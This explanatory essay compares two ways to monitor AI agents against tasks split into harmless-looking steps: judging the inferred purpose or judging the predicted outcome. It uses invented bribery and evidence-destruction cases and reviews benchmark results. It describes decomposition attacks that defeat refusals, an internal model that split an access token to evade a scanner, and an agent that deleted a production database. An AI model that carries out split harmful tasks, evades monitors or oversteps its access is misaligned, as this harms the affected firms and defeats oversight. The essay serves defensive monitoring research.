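# Judging sequences of harmless-looking AI agent actions by inferred purpose or by predicted outcome

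## A forbidden task split into permitted steps, and two ways to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model and the software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file, querying a database, sending an email or scheduling a payment. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, describes an agent's work as a repeating cycle of the user's prompt, the agent's action, the observation returned by the environment, and the agent's response. An agent's action sequence is the ordered series of requests, tool calls and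 results, whether in one session or across several.

Developers train agents to refuse certain tasks, and this usually works when a user asks for one outright. But a user can also split the task into steps that each look permitted. Attackers already use this method, called decomposition. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent and withheld their purpose. They also told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. The group tried to get into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

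When a forbidden task is split into steps that are each permitted, a restriction has to apply to the whole sequence. It can block the sequence when a forbidden purpose best explains the steps, or when the steps are likely to lead to a forbidden result.

### Two invented examples

Both cases below are made up. Each has a counterpart in which someone with a good reason makes the same requests in the same order.

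In the PERMIT case, a building firm is waiting for a permit. A manager asks the firm's agent to list the officials who will decide on it. Two days later, he asks which local consultancies the officials' relatives run. The following week, he has the agent draft an advisory contract with one of those consultancies, and on a later day he has it schedule the fee for the week before the decision. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they arrange a bribe in the form of a consulting fee.

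In the honest version of the case, another firm makes the same four requests. Its compliance officer wants the lists of officials and relatives to check suppliers for conflicts of interest. One of the consultancies on the list is the only drainage engineering firm in the district. The official whose sister owns it has disclosed the connection and withdrawn from the decision. The fee is due that week because the drainage report is due then.

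An employee who has been stealing refunds asks the company's agent to disable a database's backups, then to shorten how long the system keeps its logs, then to delete the table that records the refunds. Once the agent has done all three, the records are gone, there is no recent backup, and the log entries that could identify him will soon expire.

In the legitimate version of this case, an engineer who is retiring an old system asks for the same three steps. The company has moved the data elsewhere. The backups cost money, the old logs hold customer details that the company has promised to erase, and nobody uses the table any more.

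An agent can destroy a database without splitting the task into steps. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of Jeremy Crane, whose company PocketOS builds software for car rental businesses. He said a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to the cloud provider. A check on that call could in principle have stopped it. In DATABASE, the destructive call comes last, and the earlier housekeeping makes it so damaging, because dropping a table is only a nuisance when last night's backup exists.

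### What a check on each action misses

A monitor is a system, separate from the agent, that reads the agent's action sequence and can flag or block it. Many monitors are language models, called guard models. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives the usual definition of a guard model as an auxiliary model, specialised for safety, that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without modifying that model. A per-action check is a monitor that judges one action at a time, normally just before the action runs.

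Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a check of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces a human clicking "approve". The classifier doesn't check file reads and edits inside the project directory, but it must approve most other tool calls, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

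This classifier reads the user's messages as well as the agent's tool calls, and it treats a chain of commands on one line as a single action. But at each call it decides only whether that call breaks one of about twenty default rules and whether the user authorised it. One group of rules covers weakening a system's security, for instance by disabling its logging. The classifier might therefore flag the second step of DATABASE without detecting the overall pattern. It might also let that step through, because shortening log retention is not quite the same as disabling logging and the employee explicitly asked for it. PERMIT appears to break none of the default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and bypassing review. The manager also authorised each step himself.

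The difficulty is worse for a check that has only the current action as its input. Such a check must return the same verdict on an action wherever the action occurs. It can stop PERMIT only by refusing everyone at least one of the four steps: no lists of officials, say, or no payments in the week before a public decision. Tightening the check does not help, because the information that separates a bribe from a conflict-of-interest review is not in any one of the steps. (In the honest twin some of it is not in the four steps together, either.)

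Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) state formally in *SafetyDrift* that a check safe(*a*ₜ | contextₜ) may be true for every action *a*ₜ in its immediate context while the trace as a whole violates a safety property. Their standard case is an agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary outside the company. For each step in 72 recorded runs, they asked a small language model, with no memory of the earlier steps, whether the action was a violation. It caught 52.6% of the 38 runs that ended in a violation. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flagged, was 38.2% on the other 34. When the model could also read the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%, so the added history made it flag more runs of both kinds but barely improved its ability to tell them apart.

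Those percentages are rough. With so few runs, the 95% interval around the 52.6% is 37% to 68%. The labels also came mostly from fixed rules about which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was, without checking what an email contained, so a judge that correctly approved a properly cleaned summary could have been marked wrong.

A useful monitor has to judge a sequence while it is still under way. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *PASTABench* that checks on single steps miss how risk accumulates, while judgments of complete sequences come after the harm. They had 16 language models read 1,139 unfolding sequences and decide when to interrupt. The best model named the right type of risk and stepped in between the first warning sign and the point of irreversible harm in only 40.74% of cases. It interrupted too early in a further 31%. A monitor needs the history of a sequence,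 but it also needs a standard for judging that history.

### An experiment with 253 split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much an attacker gains by splitting a task, using a new benchmark called DECOMPBENCH. Earlier test sets split up existing harmful tasks, which often left a visibly harmful piece. Kothamasu and colleagues instead started with 335 elementary capabilities of an office software environment, each of them neutral, such as querying a database, posting a message or changing a file. They wrote 101 templates by hand in which harm arises only when several capabilities work together. From these they generated 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A typical task runs across two or three services, such as a code repository, a database and a file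 store.

Seven agents then attempted each task in two forms. In the whole form, the agent received the harmful request as one prompt. In the split form, it received a series of subtasks, six on average, and the researchers cleared the conversation history between subtasks. This imitates an attacker who opens a new account for every step. Only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over. A task counted as complete when all its checkpoints passed. Most checkpoints were automatic tests, such as checking whether a table now contained a particular row.

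| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

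Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Refusals fell this much even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its subtasks. The six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks even when they were whole.

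Most of the failed split tasks failed because the agent made a mistake, such as a malformed command or a wrong value, rather than because it refused. The two newest closed models in the table, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same families, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Judging by their figures, caution seems to have contributed too. GPT-5.6-sol completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini and refused 11 points more, so refusals could account for about half the gap. Between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, they could account for about a third. These proportions are rough because the larger models had only one run each.

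Refusals come from the agent itself, so a quality control that Kothamasu and colleagues ran is more informative about a separate monitor. They showed three guard models all 1,522 subtasks, one at a time and without the parent task, and the guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them benign on average. Any of these guards, used to check each action separately, would have let nearly all of them through. The researchers had set out to produce subtasks that look harmless alone, so the result shows that such splits exist for a wide range of tasks, but not how often a real attacker would manage one.

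They also tried an obvious shortcut for an attacker: giving each whole task to a weak model with its safety training removed. The model refused none of the 253 tasks but failed to complete any. The advantage of splitting a task is that the attacker can use a stronger agent.

The DECOMPBENCH paper concludes that current safeguards fail to reason reliably about intent that builds up across subtasks. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the history was cleared and no agent saw the earlier requests. The results show only that safeguards fail when they judge one request at a time. DECOMPBENCH doesn't test how well a monitor that saw the full sequence would do, and because all 253 tasks are malicious, it can't measure how many honest users such a monitor would stop.

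### The purpose rule and the outcome rule

Suppose a monitor does have the sequence so far. Call it *h*ₜ, everything up to step *t*. The aggregate purpose is the goal that best explains *h*ₜ as a whole. The end state is the condition of the world after the sequence, and whatever follows from it, is complete. Two rules are then available:

- Purpose rule: block at step *t* if P(the aggregate purpose is on the list of prohibited purposes | *h*ₜ) ≥ α.
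- Outcome rule: block at step *t* if P(the end state is on the list of prohibited end states | *h*ₜ, and the agent carries on) ≥ β.

The thresholds α and β are policy choices. Lowering either one catches more harmful sequences but raises the false-positive rate. A monitor applies the purpose rule through intent inference, weighing the goals that could have produced the steps. It applies the outcome rule through outcome prediction, estimating what the steps will lead to.

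After the third request in PERMIT, the verdict under the purpose rule depends on whether bribery explains the two searches and the draft contract better than a compliance review does. Under the outcome rule, it depends on whether the list of prohibited end states includes a fee to an official's relative shortly before the official decides. In DATABASE, the outcome is easy to forecast, because a deleted table with no fresh backup is a plain fact about a computer system, but the purpose is hard to infer. The twins are hard to judge under both rules. Each of these examples is a dual-use sequence, meaning that honest and malicious users both have reason to request it.

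People who build monitors do not always distinguish the two standards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been working on. When a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token into fragments that the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them later. OpenAI first writes that checks on single actions no longer suffice "to track the intent of the overall trajectory", but shortly afterwards frames the question as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Either standard would have condemned the model's actions in this incident, since it had openly stated that it meant to get round the scanner and nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the entire trajectory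 and can pause the session.

An action sequence can serve the purposes of more than one party, which further complicates the purpose rule. Jiang and colleagues distinguish attacks by the user from attacks through the environment, in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. NIST lists it as a risk, and separately lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with pursues misaligned objectives.

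The same three tool calls in DATABASE could arise in each of these ways. In the original version, the purpose is the thieving employee's. If an outsider has hidden the three instructions in a support ticket, the purpose is the outsider's, and the user may have asked only for a summary of the day's tickets. In a third version, an engineer asks the agent to reduce the storage bill, and the agent chooses the three calls itself. A monitor that infers intent therefore has to estimate both what the purpose is and whose it is. If it considered only the user, it would find nothing wrong when the user had asked only for a summary.

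Anthropic's list of reasons an agent might do something dangerous includes planted instructions and a misaligned model, but also two in which nobody means any harm. An overeager agent, trying to help, does something the user would not have allowed. A mistaken agent deletes a live database table because it believes the table is a test copy. In the second case, the table is lost even though nobody has a prohibited purpose for a monitor to infer.

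## The case for judging the purpose behind the sequence

A monitor that looks only for prohibited purposes would let the mistaken agent delete its table. Supporters of the purpose rule can accept this because companies have other protections against mistakes, such as backups and a confirmation prompt before a deletion. Those protections work on an agent that has confused two databases, since it isn't trying to get around them. The thief in DATABASE does try to get around them. He removes the backups first, and if the agent declined to help, he would look for another way to make the records unrecoverable.

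The best reason to judge purpose is that a goal explains why scattered steps belong together. None of the four PERMIT requests mentions a bribe, and more than a week separates the first from the last. But someone who wants to pay an official through a relative has to learn who will decide, find a relative with a business, create a reason to pay that business, and time the payment. A monitor that has identified the goal can also anticipate other ways of reaching it. If the agent refuses to draft the contract, the manager might ask about a donation to a club that the official chairs, and the earlier requests would make the donation look suspicious too. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes a model of this sort of reasoning in a simple animated world. The model infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and predicts what the agent will do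 when the constraints around it change.

A purpose can also become apparent before any damage is done. After the third request in PERMIT, the firm has a draft contract but has not paid anyone, so a monitor that intervenes at that point prevents the bribe.

Judging purpose also distinguishes someone who plans harm from someone who causes it by accident. Suppose two firms pay the same consultancy the same fee in the same week. One manager chose the consultancy because the official's sister owns it, while the other found it in a trade directory and never learned who owned it. The purpose rule would stop only the first payment.

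### Working back from steps to a goal

Researchers were inferring goals from behaviour long before language models could act as agents. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people understand one another through Bayesian inverse planning, which means working backwards from someone's actions to their goal. The method relies on what they call the principle of rationality, the expectation that people plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs about the world. This expectation lets an observer predict what someone would do in pursuit of each possible goal, then compare those predictions with what the person actually did.

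Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. For a goal *g* and steps *a*₁ to *a*ₜ,

P(*g* | *a*₁ … *a*ₜ) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ … *a*ₜ | *g*).

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how common the goal is before the observer sees any steps. The second, the likelihood, is how probable these steps are for someone who has that goal. A monitor using this method would list the candidate goals. After each new step, it would estimate how likely that step is under each goal and update the goals' probabilities.

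Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, found a way to get the likelihoods from a planner, a program that searches for the most efficient series of actions that reaches a goal. Earlier systems mostly compared behaviour with a handwritten library of known plans, whereas theirs needed only a description of the possible actions and a list of goals. In their 2009 version, a goal explains the observed steps if some optimal plan for that goal contains them. This test is strict, because one wasted step is enough to rule out the true goal.

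Ramírez and Geffner (2010) relaxed it a year later in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. For each goal, their method finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed steps and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The difference between the two costs determines how probable the steps are under that goal. In PERMIT, a manager who only wants a drainage report can get one without researching the officials' relatives, so the search adds effort for no benefit. A manager who wants to bribe an official through a relative would find the search hard to avoid. It is therefore evidence of bribery, even though it is harmless in itself.

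Ramírez and Geffner assume in their method that every action has a fixed effect and that agent and observer both have complete information about the starting situation. Neither assumption holds in an office. A monitor reading the PERMIT requests may not know whether the official has disclosed his sister's firm, and nobody has written down a formal model of everything an office agent can do. A language model can estimate the likelihoods without a formal model, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on its judgement.

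### PERMIT in numbers

Suppose one in every 1,000 firms using an agent while waiting for a permit intends to bribe an official. The likelihood ratio for a request is the probability that a briber would make it divided by the probability that another firm would. A ratio of 5 means bribers are five times as likely as other firms to make the request. All the figures here are invented.

| Request | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bribery afterwards |
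|---|---|---|
| List the officials who will decide | 2 | 0.2% |
| Find consultancies their relatives run | 5 | 1.0% |
| Draft a contract with one of them | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Schedule the fee for the week before the decision | 4 | 5.7% |

The four ratios multiply to 60, so the starting odds of 1 to 999 become 60 to 999, a probability of about 6%. The four suspicious requests have made bribery almost sixty times as likely, but it is still improbable. A monitor with the threshold α set at 50% would let the sequence finish. If α were 5%, the monitor would block the last request, but it would stop about 17 honest firms for each briber because bribery is so rare.

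Multiplying the ratios this way overstates the evidence because it assumes that the steps are independent once the goal is known. An honest manager who has asked for the officials is more likely than other honest managers to ask about their relatives, since a conflict-of-interest review involves both. The second request therefore adds less evidence than its ratio of 5 suggests. If the ratio were 2, the final probability would be 2.3%.

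The error can also make the probability too low. A ratio of 1.5 suits an ordinary contract with a consultancy, but the contract is much less ordinary if the manager found the consultancy by searching for officials' relatives. If that history raises the ratio to 10, the final probability is 29%. The correct calculation judges each step in light of the steps before it, using P(*a*ₜ | *g*, *h*ₜ₋₁) rather than P(*a*ₜ | *g*). This matters especially for decomposition, since an attacker picks steps that look innocent separately. A monitor that scores each step without its history and adds up the scores is still a per-action check.

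### What it means to intend a result

The calculation assumes that "intends to bribe an official" is well defined. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that applies to both people and AI systems. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome its action caused if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had that alternative been certain to cause the same outcome.

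In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not set the fire if the money were coming anyway. He would still want to set it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

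The same test distinguishes the PERMIT twins. If the permit were certain, the briber would have no reason to pay the consultancy, but the honest firm would still need its drainage report. In DATABASE, if the refund records were already unrecoverable, the thief could leave the backups alone, but the engineer would still want to stop paying for them.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention that needs no access to an agent's beliefs or goals. An agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is already guaranteed. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. In a test of GPT-4,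 a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by the behavioural definition its first answer was intended to get an ambulance called.

The two versions provably agree only for an agent that chooses the best policy however its environment changes and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems do not meet these conditions, and one of the GPT-4 tests shows how the behavioural version can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more likely alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but a naive reading of the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

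A live monitor faces a harder problem because it sees only one sequence and cannot replay the week with the permit already granted. It could rerun the agent in a simulated copy of the environment, which might reveal whether the agent has a goal of its own, but it has no simulated copy of the manager. For a user's purpose, the definition is therefore mostly useful for specifying what the monitor should estimate. The definition also covers only what lawyers call direct intent, so a purpose rule built on it would clear Bob of destroying the car.

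### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can perform a rough version of goal recognition if a developer gives it the steps so far and asks what they are for. InferAct, a monitor introduced in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), infers the task that would explain the agent's actions and their results, then compares that task with the user's request. To limit overhead, it runs only when the agent attempts an action from a list of critical ones, such as clicking "Buy Now". In one case, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and InferAct detected that the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones.

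Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on shopping, household and question-answering tasks with three language models, all now old. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, InferAct scored higher than every alternative on a measure that balances catching wrong actions against leaving correct ones alone. One alternative was asking the model whether the agent's work was correct, so making a monitor state the purpose before judging it seems to help. But comparing the inferred task with the user's request relies on the user being honest, and in PERMIT the two would match perfectly.

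When users are malicious, the monitor has to compare the purpose it infers with a list of prohibited ones. Chen, Joshi and colleagues developed such a monitor in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025). According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a language model rereads all the user's requests after each new one, estimates the probability that the user's goal is harmful, and halts the work once that probability crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as the monitor and found that small models with well-designed prompts, including worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

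An early version of that work, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, reported less encouraging results on 50 split agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. The best language-model monitors classified intent as malicious or benign with up to 86% accuracy and could describe the user's goal in words. But accuracy dropped drastically when the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests into the sequence. More capable models were not always better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor voting among several monitors reliably helped.

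An unrelated request should have little effect on a Bayesian estimate of the probability of bribery. If bribers and honest managers are equally likely to ask for a restaurant booking, the request has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. But a language model evaluates the list as a whole, so it is not guaranteed to disregard irrelevant requests, and may rate the list as more innocent if half of it is restaurant bookings.

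### When the flag comes

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured when monitors raise their first flag. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. It includes 1,165 built on Chen and colleagues' split requests, half of them harmful, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. A further 2,828 involve instructions planted in a tool result, such as an email, and 1,644 are controls in which the agent refuses to continue.

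A first flag earns credit only if it falls in the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the harmful goal. In one example, a user wants to steal a company's financial data. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, uses the stolen passwords to log in, and sends the data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft is too early and one at message 71 is too late. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions, which the agent usually obeys at once.

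The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompted language models and three configurations of guard models. Each prompted monitor scored messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. The flagging threshold had to be high enough that the monitor flagged no more than 10% of harmless records. The table shows four configurations, all using Gemma 4. AUC is the chance that a random harmful record receives a higher peak score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

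| What the monitor judges | Split: AUC | Split: caught | Split: in window | Planted: AUC | Planted: caught | Planted: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current action, without history | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none within budget | none within budget |
| Current action, with history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
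| Suspicious quotations from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On split tasks, the monitor that judged intent had the highest AUC and caught the most attacks, while the monitor that saw only the current message missed over a fifth. This supports the claim that purpose connects scattered steps. Mixing in unrelated requests, which had been a problem in the early paper, lowered the catch rate by only one to five percentage points across the configurations running on Gemma 4. Newer models may explain part of the change. The mixing was also lighter, since Pramod and colleagues filled each gap between harmful requests with probability one half, while Chen and colleagues made every other request harmless.

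The intent monitor timed its flags badly. Even at its best threshold, its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of split tasks, and nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. When the monitor judged the agent's current action instead, with the same history available, the share rose to 43.3%.

Most of that gap comes from where the two monitors can place a flag. The intent monitor scores every message, including the user's, and it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Those flags don't count in a window that starts with the agent's reply. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, the intent monitor reached 41.0%, close to the other monitor's 43.3%.

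Both figures are also too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless records they used to measure false alarms. With thresholds set on separate records, the intent monitor's figure fell to 3.8% and the action monitor's to 21.4%, so neither monitor reliably raises its first flag inside the window.

How much an early flag matters is debatable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three of their monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's credentials, which their definition of harm deliberately excludes. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label had been placed too late. Only one had no basis. A supporter of the purpose rule could fairly call the eighteen successes, since the monitor had detected the plan before anyone received the email.

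But someone preparing a phishing exercise for a company's own staff drafts the same email. The benchmark's harmless records are similarly structured ordinary tasks rather than legitimate tasks with the same actions as the attacks, so the 10% limit on false alarms doesn't protect that user.

### Whose intent the monitor is judging

The intent monitor failed on planted instructions, where the user is innocent. Its AUC was 0.521, and it gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless records, so no threshold could keep false alarms within 10%. The researchers included the planted instruction in every record, and the agent obeys it in the harmful ones and ignores it in the harmless ones. A monitor that checks the tasks for malicious intent therefore detects the same malicious text in both. A monitor that checks the agent's current action distinguished them with an AUC of 0.985.

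The failure shows what can go wrong when a monitor infers a purpose without identifying whose it is. The monitor had to identify "the overall intention of these tasks", as if the user's request and a stranger's instruction in an email formed one plan. A better prompt might have it identify separately what the user wants, what the planted text is meant to achieve, and which of the two the agent is serving. The benchmark has no monitor that does this, and it doesn't compare the purpose rule with the outcome rule. The monitor that did well rates how *malicious* the current action is, given everything that came before. That is partly a judgement of purpose, and it includes no forecast of the end state.

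Each of the benchmark's refusal controls copies a harmful record up to the point where the agent declines to continue. When the agent refused at its first harmful step, the intent monitor still flagged about 95% of the records, compared with 47% for the monitor that judged the current action. The intent monitor's scores for the refusal messages themselves averaged 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines to help because the pattern looks like fraud, a monitor looking for fraudulent intent treats the message as further evidence of fraud.

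Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to stop anyway. Under the purpose rule, that is debatable, because the refusal doesn't change the user's goal and he may try again from another account. Flagging a refusal accomplishes nothing if the flag blocks an action, but it may be worthwhile if the flag sends the account to a human reviewer. They rightly point out, though, that this uses review capacity meant for attacks in progress.

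The results were fairly consistent across monitors. For all ten models tested on split tasks, judging the current action with history gave better timing than judging intent. On planted instructions, the intent monitor's AUC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across the nine models that ran it.

One of Chen and colleagues' prompts is close to textbook goal recognition. With it, the monitor lists up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and gives each a probability of harm. On Gemma 4, this monitor matched the plain intent monitor's AUC of 0.960 on split tasks, and 20.1% of its first flags fell in the window. However, its score is the highest of these probabilities, so one harmful but far-fetched hypothesis can determine the result. Under Bayes' rule, the score would also depend on how well each hypothesis explains the steps.

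The prompts with worked examples, which had done well for Chen and colleagues, had no usable threshold on Gemma 4 because 10% to 31% of harmless records received the top score. A 10% limit on false alarms is already generous. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of core monitor and attack type on that model had no usable threshold.

The largest reservation is that the data is synthetic. One model, Gemma 4, wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result in the split tasks, and it knew the attacker's goal as it wrote. When the researchers rewrote 50 of the records without telling it the goal, the intent monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so the effect of this leak seems small. Language models also decided which message marked the start of harm in the split tasks. A second model relabelled 40 records and chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers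 also warn that good scores don't show that the monitor is robust against an attacker deliberately trying to evade it.

### Many goals fit the same steps

A more basic objection is that behaviour may not determine purpose. If each of the four PERMIT requests is as likely under bribery as under a conflict-of-interest review, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step, and the monitor's odds between the two purposes never change. More steps of the same kind won't help. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that several explanations fit the observations equally well. Inverse planning cannot remove it, because it can only compare goals by the behaviour they predict.

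Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about AI systems. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, and the hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen so far, but they lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. No amount of watching the AI in its original setting would show which model it has. This is true even though the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, which a monitor watching a user would also have to infer.

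An attacker can also make the problem worse on purpose. The principle of rationality assumes that people take efficient steps towards their goals. An attacker who expects a monitor will choose less efficient steps that honest users take just as often, which pushes every ratio towards 1.

The usual reply is that a monitor doesn't need to identify the goal. It needs only to tell prohibited goals from permitted ones, and for that it can add up the probabilities on each side:

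P(prohibited purpose | *h*ₜ) = Σ P(*g* | *h*ₜ), summed over every prohibited goal *g*.

The manager in PERMIT might want the permit sooner, want a permit he would otherwise be refused, or want the official's goodwill for a later project. The monitor can't tell which, but it doesn't need to, because all three involve a bribe. A separate weakness is that a goal missing from the list gets no probability. Bellot and colleagues give this reply some formal support. They show that an observer can sometimes prove that an AI will not choose a particular action, even without knowing which internal model the AI has. But if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed, and nobody has specified how, the observer can't rule out any action.

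The reply works when the goals that fit the steps are mostly permitted or mostly prohibited. The phishing case comes close, since few honest projects involve collecting strangers' passwords and logging in with them. In PERMIT and DATABASE, the best permitted explanation fits about as well as the prohibited one, so a coarse distinction is no easier to draw than a fine one.

Evidence from outside the four steps could distinguish a briber from an honest manager. The agent might check whether the official has disclosed his sister's firm, or offer to send a copy of the contract to the permit office before scheduling the fee. The offer resembles Ward and colleagues' test, since the agent changes the situation and observes how the user responds. An honest firm, whose connection is already on record, loses little by accepting, while a briber would lose what he is paying for. The monitor would learn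 more from the response to this offer than from asking the manager why he wants the contract, because bribers and honest managers would give the same answer.

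## The case for judging the end state the sequence leads to

In PERMIT, a monitor that judges outcomes only has to estimate how likely the manager's requests are to end in a prohibited payment. It doesn't need to know his reasons for making them. The same idea underlies judging whether a single answer is safe instead of judging the person who asked for it.

Supporters of the outcome rule start from the purpose of a restriction. A company forbids the deletion of its only copy of the refund records because it needs them. It loses them whether a thief asked for the deletion, an outsider hid the instruction in a support ticket, or the agent mistook the live table for a test copy. A forecast of the outcome covers all three cases, and it also covers side effects. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, Bob doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car when he burns down his garage, but a forecast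 of the fire's effects would include the car's destruction.

Some accidents come from steps that are sensible on their own. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a graphics program that relies on one version of a shared driver. Later, for an unrelated job, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would stop the graphics program from working. Nobody wants that result, so there is no prohibited purpose to infer, and the monitor has to predict that the later job will undo the earlier one.

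An end state can often be written as a condition that a program can test, such as "every table of financial records has a copy less than a day old". The automatic checkpoints in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment were conditions of this kind. Testable conditions also let developers score a monitor's forecasts against what happened and train it on the results, whereas a user's purpose is much harder to check afterwards. PERMIT is harder to test, because no database records whether a payment bought influence. The list would need a stand-in, such as any fee to an official's relative in the month before a decision, which would also cover the honest firm's drainage report.

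The outcome rule also shows an honest user how to fix a refused request. An engineer who learns that his request would leave no copy of a table can make a copy and try again. This doesn't help the thief in DATABASE, because a copy would preserve the evidence against him. Under the purpose rule, an honest engineer whose requests look like a thief's has no obvious way to prove what he wants.

### The rule and its threshold

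The monitor makes its judgement before an action runs, so the outcome rule has to include the proposed action *a*ₜ along with the earlier sequence *h*ₜ₋₁. With *E* for the end state and *B* for the list of prohibited end states, the monitor blocks *a*ₜ if

P(*E* ∈ *B* | *h*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) ≥ β.

A company can derive the threshold β from the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that blocking a harmless sequence does harm *C* and letting a harmful one finish does harm *L*. If the probability of the prohibited end state is *p*, blocking has the lower expected harm when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives β = *C*/(*C* + *L*). β is 1% if losing the refund records would do 99 times as much harm as interrupting an engineer, and 50% if the two harms are equal. The same calculation could set the purpose rule's threshold α, but the harm from a bad purpose depends on what the person manages to do.

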